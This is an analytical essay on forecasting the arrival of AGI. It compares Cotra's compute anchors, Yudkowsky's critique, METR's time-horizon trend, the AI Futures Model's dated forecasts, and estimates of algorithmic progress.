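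Cotra had taken her figure for methods mainly from a 2020 study of image recognition. The study retrained six models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, and found that the compute needed had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7 times a year. Cotra then assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers could optimize directly for a narrow test like this one but not yet for a transformative model, which might also need progress on several separate problems. Her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error on methods, and the study's figure for the other 70%. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and that researchers had already found most of the large savings on an old, easy task like AlexNet's.

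Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component, but it turned out to matter most, as a comparison of training requirements shows. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. A requirement of 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, near the middle of Cotra's anchors, is a trillion times as much.

| Growth in effective compute | Source of the rate | Years to cross 12 orders of magnitude | Date, counting from mid-2020 |
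|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 | 30.2 | About 2050 |
| 3.6 times a year | The forecasts, as Crox scored them | 21.6 | About 2042 |
| 10.7 times a year | Epoch's data | 11.7 | About 2032 |
| About 22 times a year | Epoch's hardware growth, with methods improving sixfold | 9 | About 2029 |

This greatly simplifies both models. Cotra's uses a range of requirements instead of one and has growth slow as budgets reach their limit, while Davidson's includes the research loop. But it shows why the growth rate affected the date so much. With growth of 3.6 times a year, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by less than two years, while the error in the growth rate moved it by ten years. When Crox put the corrected inputs into Davidson's full model, it gave a date for AGI of about 2030.

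Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, complained in 2022 that Cotra's model used single values for such quantities instead of ranges. Ranges would have given early dates more probability. Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as those typical today.

Alexander finds the history encouraging, because correcting one or two inputs would have produced a forecast in 2020 that still looks good. That is fair for the half of the method that Crox could score, which is how fast effective compute grew. But five years of data reveal almost nothing about whether 10<sup>35</sup> or 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP is enough. The corrected date of 2030 agrees with much current opinion, but events have not confirmed it. The data test only the lowest anchor. With effective compute growing 10.7 times a year, the largest training runs passed the equivalent of 10<sup>28</sup>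 FLOP with 2020 methods in about 2025, and no transformative model appeared.

### Where ideas enter the calculation

New ideas appear in these models mostly as a rate. In Cotra's they make training cheaper by a fixed percentage each year. In *GATE* they respond to money, according to the equation

growth rate of software efficiency = θ × S<sup>−φ</sup> × I<sup>λ</sup>

where S is the efficiency already achieved, I is annual spending on software research, and θ is a constant fitted to current growth. At the default settings (λ = 0.14, φ = 0.32), doubling the research budget raises the growth rate by about 10%, and each doubling of efficiency lowers it by about 20% because the easier improvements have gone. No term in the equation stands for a discovery that might or might not happen. There is also a ceiling, by default a 10,000-fold gain from 2025, which represents the best that methods can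 do within the current paradigm of deep learning.

Cotra also mentioned another kind of progress, a "breakthrough" that would turn the training of a transformative model from "impossible" to "broadly feasible". In her framework, this fits most naturally within the 10% probability she reserved for every anchor being far too low, since no affordable amount of training with 2020 methods would then succeed. Sutskever's position resembles this case, although his milestone is different. Much of their disagreement could therefore be about whether to give this case 10% of the probability or most of it.

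### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks the brain's computation is the wrong thing to measure, however carefully one measures it. His essay, a dialogue with partly imagined opponents, breaks the arrival of AGI into three quantities: the hardware available, what people know about building minds, and the hardware needed at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be usefully graphed. The brain's computation can't be used to estimate the other two because a machine will use computation differently. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People can see that inference is absurd because they know how differently brains and chips use energy, and he thinks they would see the same about computation if they knew more about how brains and machines think.

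Cotra's defenders can reply that her model already includes falling compute requirements. Yudkowsky answers that a new method does more than reduce the compute needed to get the old one's results. If methods improved only by halving the compute they need every two to three years, he argues, researchers restricted to techniques from before the transformer should match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with only about twice the compute. A program built with 2006 techniques should play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players. He does not believe either conclusion.

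He offers no experiment to settle either case. But the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which supports part of his point, because no single multiplier can then describe how much the idea helped.

The argument also implies that estimates based on today's methods will usually be too high, because knowledge accumulates. The more distant the date, the more time researchers have to find a more efficient method. Cotra accepted a good part of this. Epoch AI reports that she thought her model gave too little probability to long-run success, because it left out other paths to transformative AI, and too much to very early success, because of unforeseen obstacles. On that reading, 2050 is closer to a loose upper bound than a best guess. Yudkowsky goes further and says forecasters should give the anchors no weight, but he offers no replacement. He holds that AGI will predictably arrive "eventually"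 but that its date is mostly unpredictable, although he once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not altogether seriously.

### Did the method change?

Six years after Cotra's report, Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was roughly right about the date but, so far, wrong about the reason. Yudkowsky had expected AGI before the 2050s because either deep learning would succeed early or people would discover something better in the meantime. Alexander thinks the first is happening. He says scaling laws have mostly held, and he sees only two breaks in the trends. One was a jump in the size of training runs around 2010, which Cotra already knew about. The other came in 2024, when reasoning models began to use more computation while answering. He doesn't consider this a new paradigm, and he thinks its effect was too small to matter much across 12 orders of magnitude.

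Alexander is also not very worried about the anchors. He says the very high and very low ones roughly cancel, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

Critics of Alexander's reply think it explains away what Yudkowsky predicted. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 probably used at most about 10 times as much as GPT-4, yet progress sped up. Reasoning accounts for much of the speedup, and it changed how extra compute turns into ability, which is the relationship Cotra's method relied on. Alexander's side can answer that the gain amounted to roughly a couple of years' progress and is hard to repeat, because answers that use ever more compute eventually cost more than a human worker.

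Neither side said in advance how large a change would count as a new idea, so both can cite reasoning models as evidence. These models kept the transformer and most of the training procedure, which fits Alexander's view. But a forecaster watching only the size of training runs would have missed them, which somewhat weakens the case for tracking progress with a single number.

The critics have a stronger case against averaging the anchors. Multiplying five guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two, typically gives an estimate that is off by a factor of four or five, because some of the errors cancel. But this helps only if every guess is about something relevant. Most of the computation in the evolution anchor belongs to nematode worms, and it is hard to see how their nervous systems bear on the computation needed to train a model. If the evolution figure is irrelevant, including it in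 the average can't correct an error at the other end of the range. The remaining anchors are also far apart, with the short- and long-horizon estimates for a brain-sized model differing by five orders of magnitude, or nine years at the growth rate the forecasts assumed.

### If present-style training can never be enough

If Sutskever is right and a human-like learner depends on a principle that current training does not supply at any scale, then R is infinite for present methods and the formula gives no date. Effective compute could still grow 10.7-fold a year and reach all of Cotra's anchors by about 2038. The resulting models might automate much work, and might even count as transformative, without learning as people do.

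Someone who accepts compute anchors could represent this view by enlarging Cotra's 10% reserve. If it rose to 60%, the six anchors would share 40% instead of 90%, and her 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050 would fall to about 21%. A full forecast would have to add the chance that somebody finds the missing principle in time, which the method does not estimate.

The discovery would bring R down from infinity to an ordinary figure, and the human-like learner would become possible as soon as developers also had enough hardware to use it. Cotra's lifetime anchor helps estimate when they would have that hardware, because it assumes a machine that learns about as efficiently as a person. She estimates that a brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in its first 30 years, roughly a hundredth of what the largest training runs used in 2025. She raised the anchor's median to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP,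 mainly because engineered devices tend to be less efficient than natural ones. She gave the anchor a weight of only 5%, partly because it made success likely at amounts of compute that developers had already used without succeeding. Sutskever would instead attribute their failure to nobody knowing how the brain learns.

If physical compute grows 3.6 times a year from 10<sup>26</sup> in 2025, it will reach even 10<sup>28</sup> in under four years. This estimate excludes improvements to today's methods, which might be useless to a new kind of learner. Hardware would then stop being the constraint before 2030, and almost any later date would have to rest on a judgment about the discovery. The main exception is Sutskever's own caveat that neurons may compute more than people think. If they compute a thousand times as much, hardware would remain a constraint for about another five years, until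 the mid-2030s.

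## Forecasts extrapolated from benchmark results

To extrapolate from benchmarks, a forecaster plots the test results of successive AI models against their release dates and extends the line until it reaches a level taken to mark the milestone. This requires no estimate of how much computation a mind needs. Ordinary tests work poorly for this because their scores stop at 100%, and models often get near the top within a few years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this ceiling by measuring how long a task can be before models start to fail at it. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and somebody can always devise a longer task. The AI Futures Project, which includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, called this "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs," according to *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer.

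### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can grade. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person distorts less than the ordinary kind. Each AI model then makes six attempts at every task, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. Finally METR fits a curve to the model's results. It can be written as

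chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>b</sup>)

where t is the human time for a task, and METR chooses h and b to match the results. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a task must be four times shorter than h for the model to have an 80% chance.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, not the chance on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. Somebody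 who already knew the project would need less time.

### From one hour to 27 hours

METR's original graph, from March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. The best public model then had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

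The two ends of this line come from different tests. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and models were soon solving too many of them. In January 2026, METR (2026) added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones, but it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. It also warned against directly comparing growth rates in the two versions over the whole period, because it had not retested all the models. By May it was telling readers not to rely on any measurement above 16 hours. The 27-hour figure could therefore only be measured with the new task set, and nobody knows exactly what it would have been on the old one.

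As a rough check, going from 1 hour to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings, which over 20 months is one every 4.2 months. That is a little slower than one every 3.6 months, so either growth sped up along the way or the sets don't quite share a scale.

Errors in the level of the horizon affect forecasts less than their size suggests. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by a little over four months. The doubling time would also be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which it may have done, but the public data can't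 settle this.

Equal steps on the graph may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models had passed that easy stretch by March 2025, so it may have made earlier progress look faster than it was, but it can't explain the fast growth since then. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal units. A trend that is straight on METR's scale could curve on an equally reasonable scale.

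### Extending the line

If d is the doubling time in months, the wait until models reach a horizon of H hours is d × log<sub>2</sub>(H ÷ 27). A work-year has about 2,000 hours and a work-month about 167.

| Horizon | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 2.6 | About 9 months (late summer 2027) | About 18 months (mid-2028) |
| One work-year | 6.2 | About 22 months (autumn 2028) | About 43 months (mid-2030) |

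These dates are for when models can complete the tasks half the time, a rate few employers would accept from a worker. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used an 80% success rate instead. With task length doubling every 170 days, it put month-long tasks four years away, in the second half of 2029. At today's rate of doubling, the same increase would take about two years and seven months, which moves the date to about March 2028.

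These forecasts depend heavily on whether the fast growth in time horizons continues. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put that growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It attributed the fast rate to the expansion of reinforcement learning and predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute budgets. METR's November figure gives the same doubling time, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, but the forecast also covers 2027.

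It is also unclear what kind of work the hours represent. METR itself expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work, and it has found that AI does worse on messy tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmark with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizons estimated from the models' general test scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If real work lagged behind the tests by a fixed period, a factor of 33 would amount to about 18 months. But Naam also finds that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, which would mean the lag is growing. Four months is a short record, and staff may hand over harder work as the models improve. Still, these figures come from the kind of work the forecasts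 are meant to cover, so they are a good reason to treat the dates in the table as early for ordinary jobs.

### How the AI Futures Model turns a trend into dates

No horizon length is a milestone by definition. In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published the AI Futures Model, which connects the trend to automated AI research in three steps.

The model first plots horizons against effective compute instead of the calendar. The forecaster chooses the horizon that an automated coder would need, and the model calculates how much effective compute that requires and when it will be available. The model then adds "research taste," the skill of choosing experiments worth running. Lifland's median assumption is that a top researcher's taste makes research about four times as productive as a median researcher's, and in the model AI's taste improves across this range as effective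 compute grows. The last step is a feedback loop like the one in Davidson's 2023 model, here operating through coding and taste. Scarce chips for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas both slow this loop.

The forecasters disagree strongly about whether doublings will come faster as horizons lengthen. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a work-year horizon would be about 17 months away, instead of 22 with a constant doubling time, and the horizon would become infinite after 36 months. An infinite horizon is meaningful, since a system that never did worse than people on longer tasks would have one. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve of this kind, but those data would not show an acceleration that begins only near human level.

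The required horizon is also largely a matter of judgment. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut it from three years to one. That change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months at the current doubling time, or about eleven months at the old one. By August 2026 the forecasters doubted whether any finite horizon would be enough, and began to give more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

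In their simplest version of this method, the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a threshold of 20 for the automated coder. The uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The threshold is easier to defend than a time horizon, but the present uplift is much harder to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, whereas a METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low. With Kokotajlo's other assumptions, starting from 4 gives September 2027 and starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030.

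The forecasts have changed a lot in a year. From August onward, they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Brendan Halstead joined as a third forecaster in that month's revision.

| Forecast made | Milestone and dates |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo's median around the end of 2029; Lifland's mid-2032, with an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo's median mid-2028; Lifland's earlier by a similar amount |
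| August 2026 | Automated coder: Halstead gives 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Superhuman AI researcher: Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: all expect it in 2027. AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks: 35% to 65% before 2028 |

The "superhuman AI researcher" is a harder milestone than the automated coder. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Yet the date the forecasters gave for it in November was earlier than the date they had given for the automated coder in April.

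Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it considered both 1.3 and 3 times plausible, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched it, and in half of those a superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. The date is later if the futures must also match a smaller speedup in May. Simpler extrapolations of research taste and of the share of Anthropic's work that AI does give dates in the second half of 2027, and an extrapolation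 of self-reported productivity gives mid-2028.

The new date deserves some caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main estimate behind the revision. The February date also comes from the few runs left after filtering a model whose predictions had just been badly wrong, and these are naturally the runs in which AI speeds up research most. Lifland and colleagues say they have not worked out why the model was wrong. But the simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on the filtered runs, also give dates well before the August forecasts.

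### If the growth of compute slows

The table of work-months and work-years assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue. Whitfill and colleagues ask what happens if one of the likely causes, the rapid growth of compute, does not. Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, algorithmic progress depends on the compute that researchers spend on experiments, with allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Once progress settles into a steady pace,

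growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. If training compute and experimental compute grow together, both sources of effective compute grow in proportion to compute. Since horizons and compute had each grown at a steady exponential rate, the authors conclude that growth in horizons is proportional to growth in compute. If one halves, so does the other.

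They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. In that scenario, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because models reach that level later and so make more of the progress toward it after compute growth has slowed.

The paper tested the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each made up of models that differ in size but share training methods. Horizons rose with training compute at nearly the same slope in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation left after accounting for differences between families and tests. This result supports the first equation, though gains leveled off somewhat among the largest models. It does not test the second equation, because methods did not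 vary within each family.

The paper assumes in its second equation that progress is compute-bound. New ideas matter in the model, but they arrive only as fast as experimental compute allows, and neither human nor AI researchers can speed them up. The paper acknowledges that this rules out a "software-only singularity," in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster on the same hardware. The seven-year delay therefore shows how much it matters if progress is compute-bound, but it is not evidence for that assumption. The historical data don't settle the question either, because adding human researchers to the equation, as an appendix does, gives the same result as long as their number grows at about the same rate as compute.

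Events since the paper count somewhat against strict proportionality. OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons had been growing at nearly the same rate, with horizons doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. Horizons now grow about tenfold a year. If the two were strictly proportional, compute would too, but estimates for the largest training runs put its growth at between 3.6- and fivefold a year. A one-time gain from reinforcement learning could explain the difference without overturning the theory. Davidson (2026) goes further in *Updates from METR report*, arguing that the speedup at Anthropic came largely from additional research labor and so rules out the view that compute is already a tight bottleneck. He still thinks compute could become one later, in which case a slowdown in hardware would delay these milestones, though perhaps not by seven years.

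### Whether checkable tasks lead to human-like learning

Trend forecasters don't need to know how a brain learns or which idea will come next. They need only assume that the mix of chips, data and ideas behind past progress will keep producing it at a similar rate. They also find out quickly when they are wrong. In an informal poll, METR staff gave on average a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. The figure reported in November was 27 hours. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own April 2025 scenario, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure later revised to 75%. By contrast, Sutskever's forecast that a human-like learner will arrive between late 2030 and late 2045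 can be proved wrong before late 2045 only if one arrives before late 2030.

Those early checks test the slope of the line, not whether it leads to the milestone. Someone who thinks AI still lacks a necessary idea can accept every point on METR's graph, because developers train models heavily on work that a program can grade, and METR measures its horizons on similar work. Sutskever's student who practiced for 10,000 hours would also show a strong upward trend in programming contests. The comparison with newcomers is a particular problem, because experienced employees' advantage comes largely from what they have learned on the job, and the test leaves most of that out. None of the tasks measures whether a model gets better at its work after months of doing it.

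Results on METR's new tasks give some support to this objection. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) separately tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard for an employee. But METR also reports that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, so scores that are low today may rise.

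The forecasters' main reply is that their milestones don't require human-like learning. Kokotajlo thinks much larger versions of present systems could automate nearly all AI research. Those systems could still need more data than a person and not retain what they learn on the job as a person does. A company could make up for some of this with more training examples, written notes and many copies working at once. Halstead argues that a different weakness, AI's unreliable judgment, has already been holding down the measured uplift, so the trend should partly account for it. The same reasoning applies to the lack of continual learning, as long as that weakness doesn't matter more as the work gets longer.

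The ability to learn during a task may well matter more as tasks get longer. A new hire can finish a two-hour task with what they already know, but a year-long research project requires learning a great deal along the way. If present models have no adequate substitute for that learning, their time horizons should stop growing somewhere between a day and a year, and at the current rate METR would be able to detect the plateau by the end of 2028.

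## The view that past trends already include the breakthroughs

Some trend forecasters would hardly change their dates if METR's graph went flat, even though Sutskever would then seem to have been right. They would expect researchers to find a way around the obstacle, as they have before. In the years the graphs cover, researchers replaced the LSTM with the transformer, learned to train chatbots from human feedback, and then taught models to reason at length before answering. Nobody could have predicted when these ideas would come, but AI ability kept rising throughout. On this view, the trend reflects both chips and ideas, so extending it assumes that good ideas will keep coming at the same rate. A forecaster can therefore agree with Sutskever that progress needs a discovery, since past progress did too.

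The record looks steady enough to support this view. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares 179 models on a single scale, and its method does not assume steady growth. The best scores still rise in a nearly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Older fields show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the image-recognition study that Cotra relied on, quotes a 2013 review by Katja Grace, who compared gains from better algorithms and faster hardware over several decades in chess, Go, physics simulation and two standard computing problems. Algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware, mostly through small improvements that formed a "relatively smooth curve on the scale of years." Grace considered these figures optimistic, partly because people tend to notice and measure the problems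 on which progress is fast.

Scott Alexander made the boldest version of the argument in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He grants that large language models will never become AGI, but denies that AGI must therefore be far away. One of his reasons is a calculation of how long the wait for a new method tends to last, and the other is how companies respond when a method stops improving. While language models keep improving with scale, a company doesn't need a replacement and won't risk betting on one. If they ever stop, Alexander expects "a few months of confusion" as companies try the alternative proposals they already have. He expects one of these to work, and progress to resume from where it stopped, at the same rate. If he is right, a forecaster who had extended the language-model trend would get the date about right and be wrong only about what kind of system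 arrived.

He also thinks the replacement would build on most of the same earlier research as present systems. It would very likely still use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. He points out that LeCun and Marcus mostly think the field went wrong with the transformer and the language model, which are fairly recent developments.

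### When no replacement is ready

Reasoning models are the best-documented case of a new idea arriving in the middle of a trend, and the trend became steeper. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best fit with one change of slope puts the change in April 2024, with growth on its index rising from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar acceleration in a later version of the index, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024. Someone who extended the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

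Alexander can accept an error in that direction, since it would mean AI arrives sooner. The apparent acceleration may not be real. It starts some months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and in simulated histories with no acceleration, the same procedure falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. But if a new idea did double the slope, then the slope depends on which ideas people find, and the next one could increase it by less.

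A more serious problem is that progress would probably have been slower without reasoning models. They set every new record on the scale after October 2024, up to the paper's publication. GPT-4.5, the strongest model without reasoning among those the paper lists, scored 2.09. The small reasoning model o1-mini scored 2.16, and the larger o3 scored 2.51. The 0.42-unit gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 equals about nine months of progress at the long-run rate. That probably overstates the loss, because companies without reasoning models would have worked harder on ordinary ones. Still, the line kept rising because a new method was ready when the older one was giving smaller returns, and Alexander's conclusion depends on that happening again.

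Alexander's own history of the field lists no landmarks between multi-layer networks in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Sutskever's explanation is that the good ideas of the 1990s lacked computers big enough to prove them. This supports Alexander's argument to some extent, because today's companies have the computers, but it also means that a correct proposal can exist for decades without anyone being able to tell that it is correct.

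The argument about incentives also has a tension, because if companies won't risk pursuing alternatives while language models improve, the proposals they already have will be mostly untested. Sutskever made this complaint to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the interview in which he gave his estimate of 5 to 20 years. He said scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" until everyone was doing the same thing. A few months might be long enough to choose between several nearly finished methods, but it is less clear that they would be long enough to finish one. If the missing principle exists only as a secret at SSI, other companies have no version of it to develop.

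A new kind of learner might also start below the level language models had reached. The learner Sutskever compares to an eager 15-year-old would at first do worse than present models on most of the tests behind the trend line. Alexander argues that it would catch up quickly, because any large company could now give a promising method enough compute for a brain-sized model. That may be true once somebody has the method, but until then the trend line would be flat for an unknown length of time. Past data can rule this out only if the trend has already continued through many such changes of method, and how many there have been depends on what past progress in methods consisted of.

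### What the efficiency figures count

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress indirectly. They measure how much models have improved, subtract the part that extra training compute explains, and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for labor and capital.

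The sixfold yearly estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes from the equation

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much additional compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, the paper looks within three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which kept the same methods across different sizes. The average is 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e<sup>0.297 ÷ 0.168</sup> is about 6. The weak point is k. The first two Llama families imply savings of about fivefold and fourfold a year, the third implies twentyfold, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. At 1, methods would have contributed nothing.

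Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found a different fault in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study that estimated roughly threefold progress a year. The study inferred the value of data and model size from models that companies had built, but companies choose how much data to use and how large a model to build knowing how good their methods are. Suppose Anthropic's methods are good enough for it to lead with a modest amount of data, while xAI needs a huge amount to keep up. Comparing them would make data look less useful than it is, so an analyst would credit too much of the improvement over the years to methods. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the analyst would credit too little to methods.

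Whitfill simulated both cases with a true improvement of 45% a year. The estimate was 93% when better methods were moderately correlated with less data, and 16.5% when they were correlated with more. Across the whole simulation, the estimate could be wrong by up to a factor of 4. Real experiments suggest an even larger error, since data helps about nine times as much in controlled training runs as the 2024 study inferred. Taken literally, that would cut the estimated improvement from threefold a year to about 13% a year. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and warns readers not to take the simulated magnitudes too seriously. The 2024 study's explanation for the discrepancy is the size of the models in its data. The Llama comparison mostly avoids this bias because methods don't vary within a model family, but it relies on 12 models from a single company.

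Kaplan has better evidence for his claim that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains, because he can see one company's internal figures. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many of the Claude models released in 2026 took far less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If models that advanced the frontier in 2026 needed no more compute than the largest runs of 2025, bigger training runs can't be the main reason they were better.

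Better methods therefore matter a great deal, but the remainder is only a total and doesn't show how many ideas contributed to it. A sixfold yearly gain could come from a hundred modest improvements or from one great idea that is still producing gains. The 2024 study acknowledges that it could not credit particular innovations or separate better data from better use of the same data.

### One large idea or many small ones

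An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose methods improve threefold a year on average, and ideas arrive at random. If each idea makes training 2% more efficient, researchers need about 55 a year. With so many ideas, chance variations largely cancel out, and in two years out of three the improvement will be between 2.6-fold and 3.5-fold. If each idea instead makes training 30 times as efficient, one every three years or so gives the same average, but about 72% of years bring no idea at all, and so does one five-year period in five. A forecaster can safely extend the trend in the first case, but in the second the average hides long waits between ideas.

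In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the ideas behind the 2024 study's total, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small transformers, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Everything they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, together gave a factor of 7.9 in these small runs. Including published estimates for changes they had not tested brought the total to less than 100.

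Much of the rest appeared when they varied the size of the training runs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended these curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They also added a calculation for "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data.

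| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes whose benefit does not depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Their total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which may come from better data or from many small improvements. Even if all of it did, the two large changes would make up more than 70% of the full gain. They conclude that progress has been "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest."

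The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figure of 352 is an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would change it considerably. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers well and have hardly tried to do the same with LSTMs, which may exaggerate the gap. The analysis stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

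If this is roughly right, efficiency should have jumped in 2017 and stayed nearly level until 2022, yet the published estimates describe steady growth. Gundlach and colleagues attribute that growth to larger training runs. The transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with the size of the run, and developers made the runs for notable models about 4.1 times larger each year. They calculate that a current transformer's lead over the LSTM would grow by about 63% a year even if nobody invented anything. Compared with an ordinary transformer from a few years ago, the same series of models has a constant twofold advantage.

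This is a problem for the claim that past trends already include breakthroughs. The smooth curve might mostly reflect spending on chips, with one idea from 2017, the transformer, becoming more valuable as that spending grew. Extending the curve would still work as long as training runs keep growing and transformers keep improving with scale. But we would learn little from it about what happens when they stop, because the curve would cover only one or two changes as large as the transformer.

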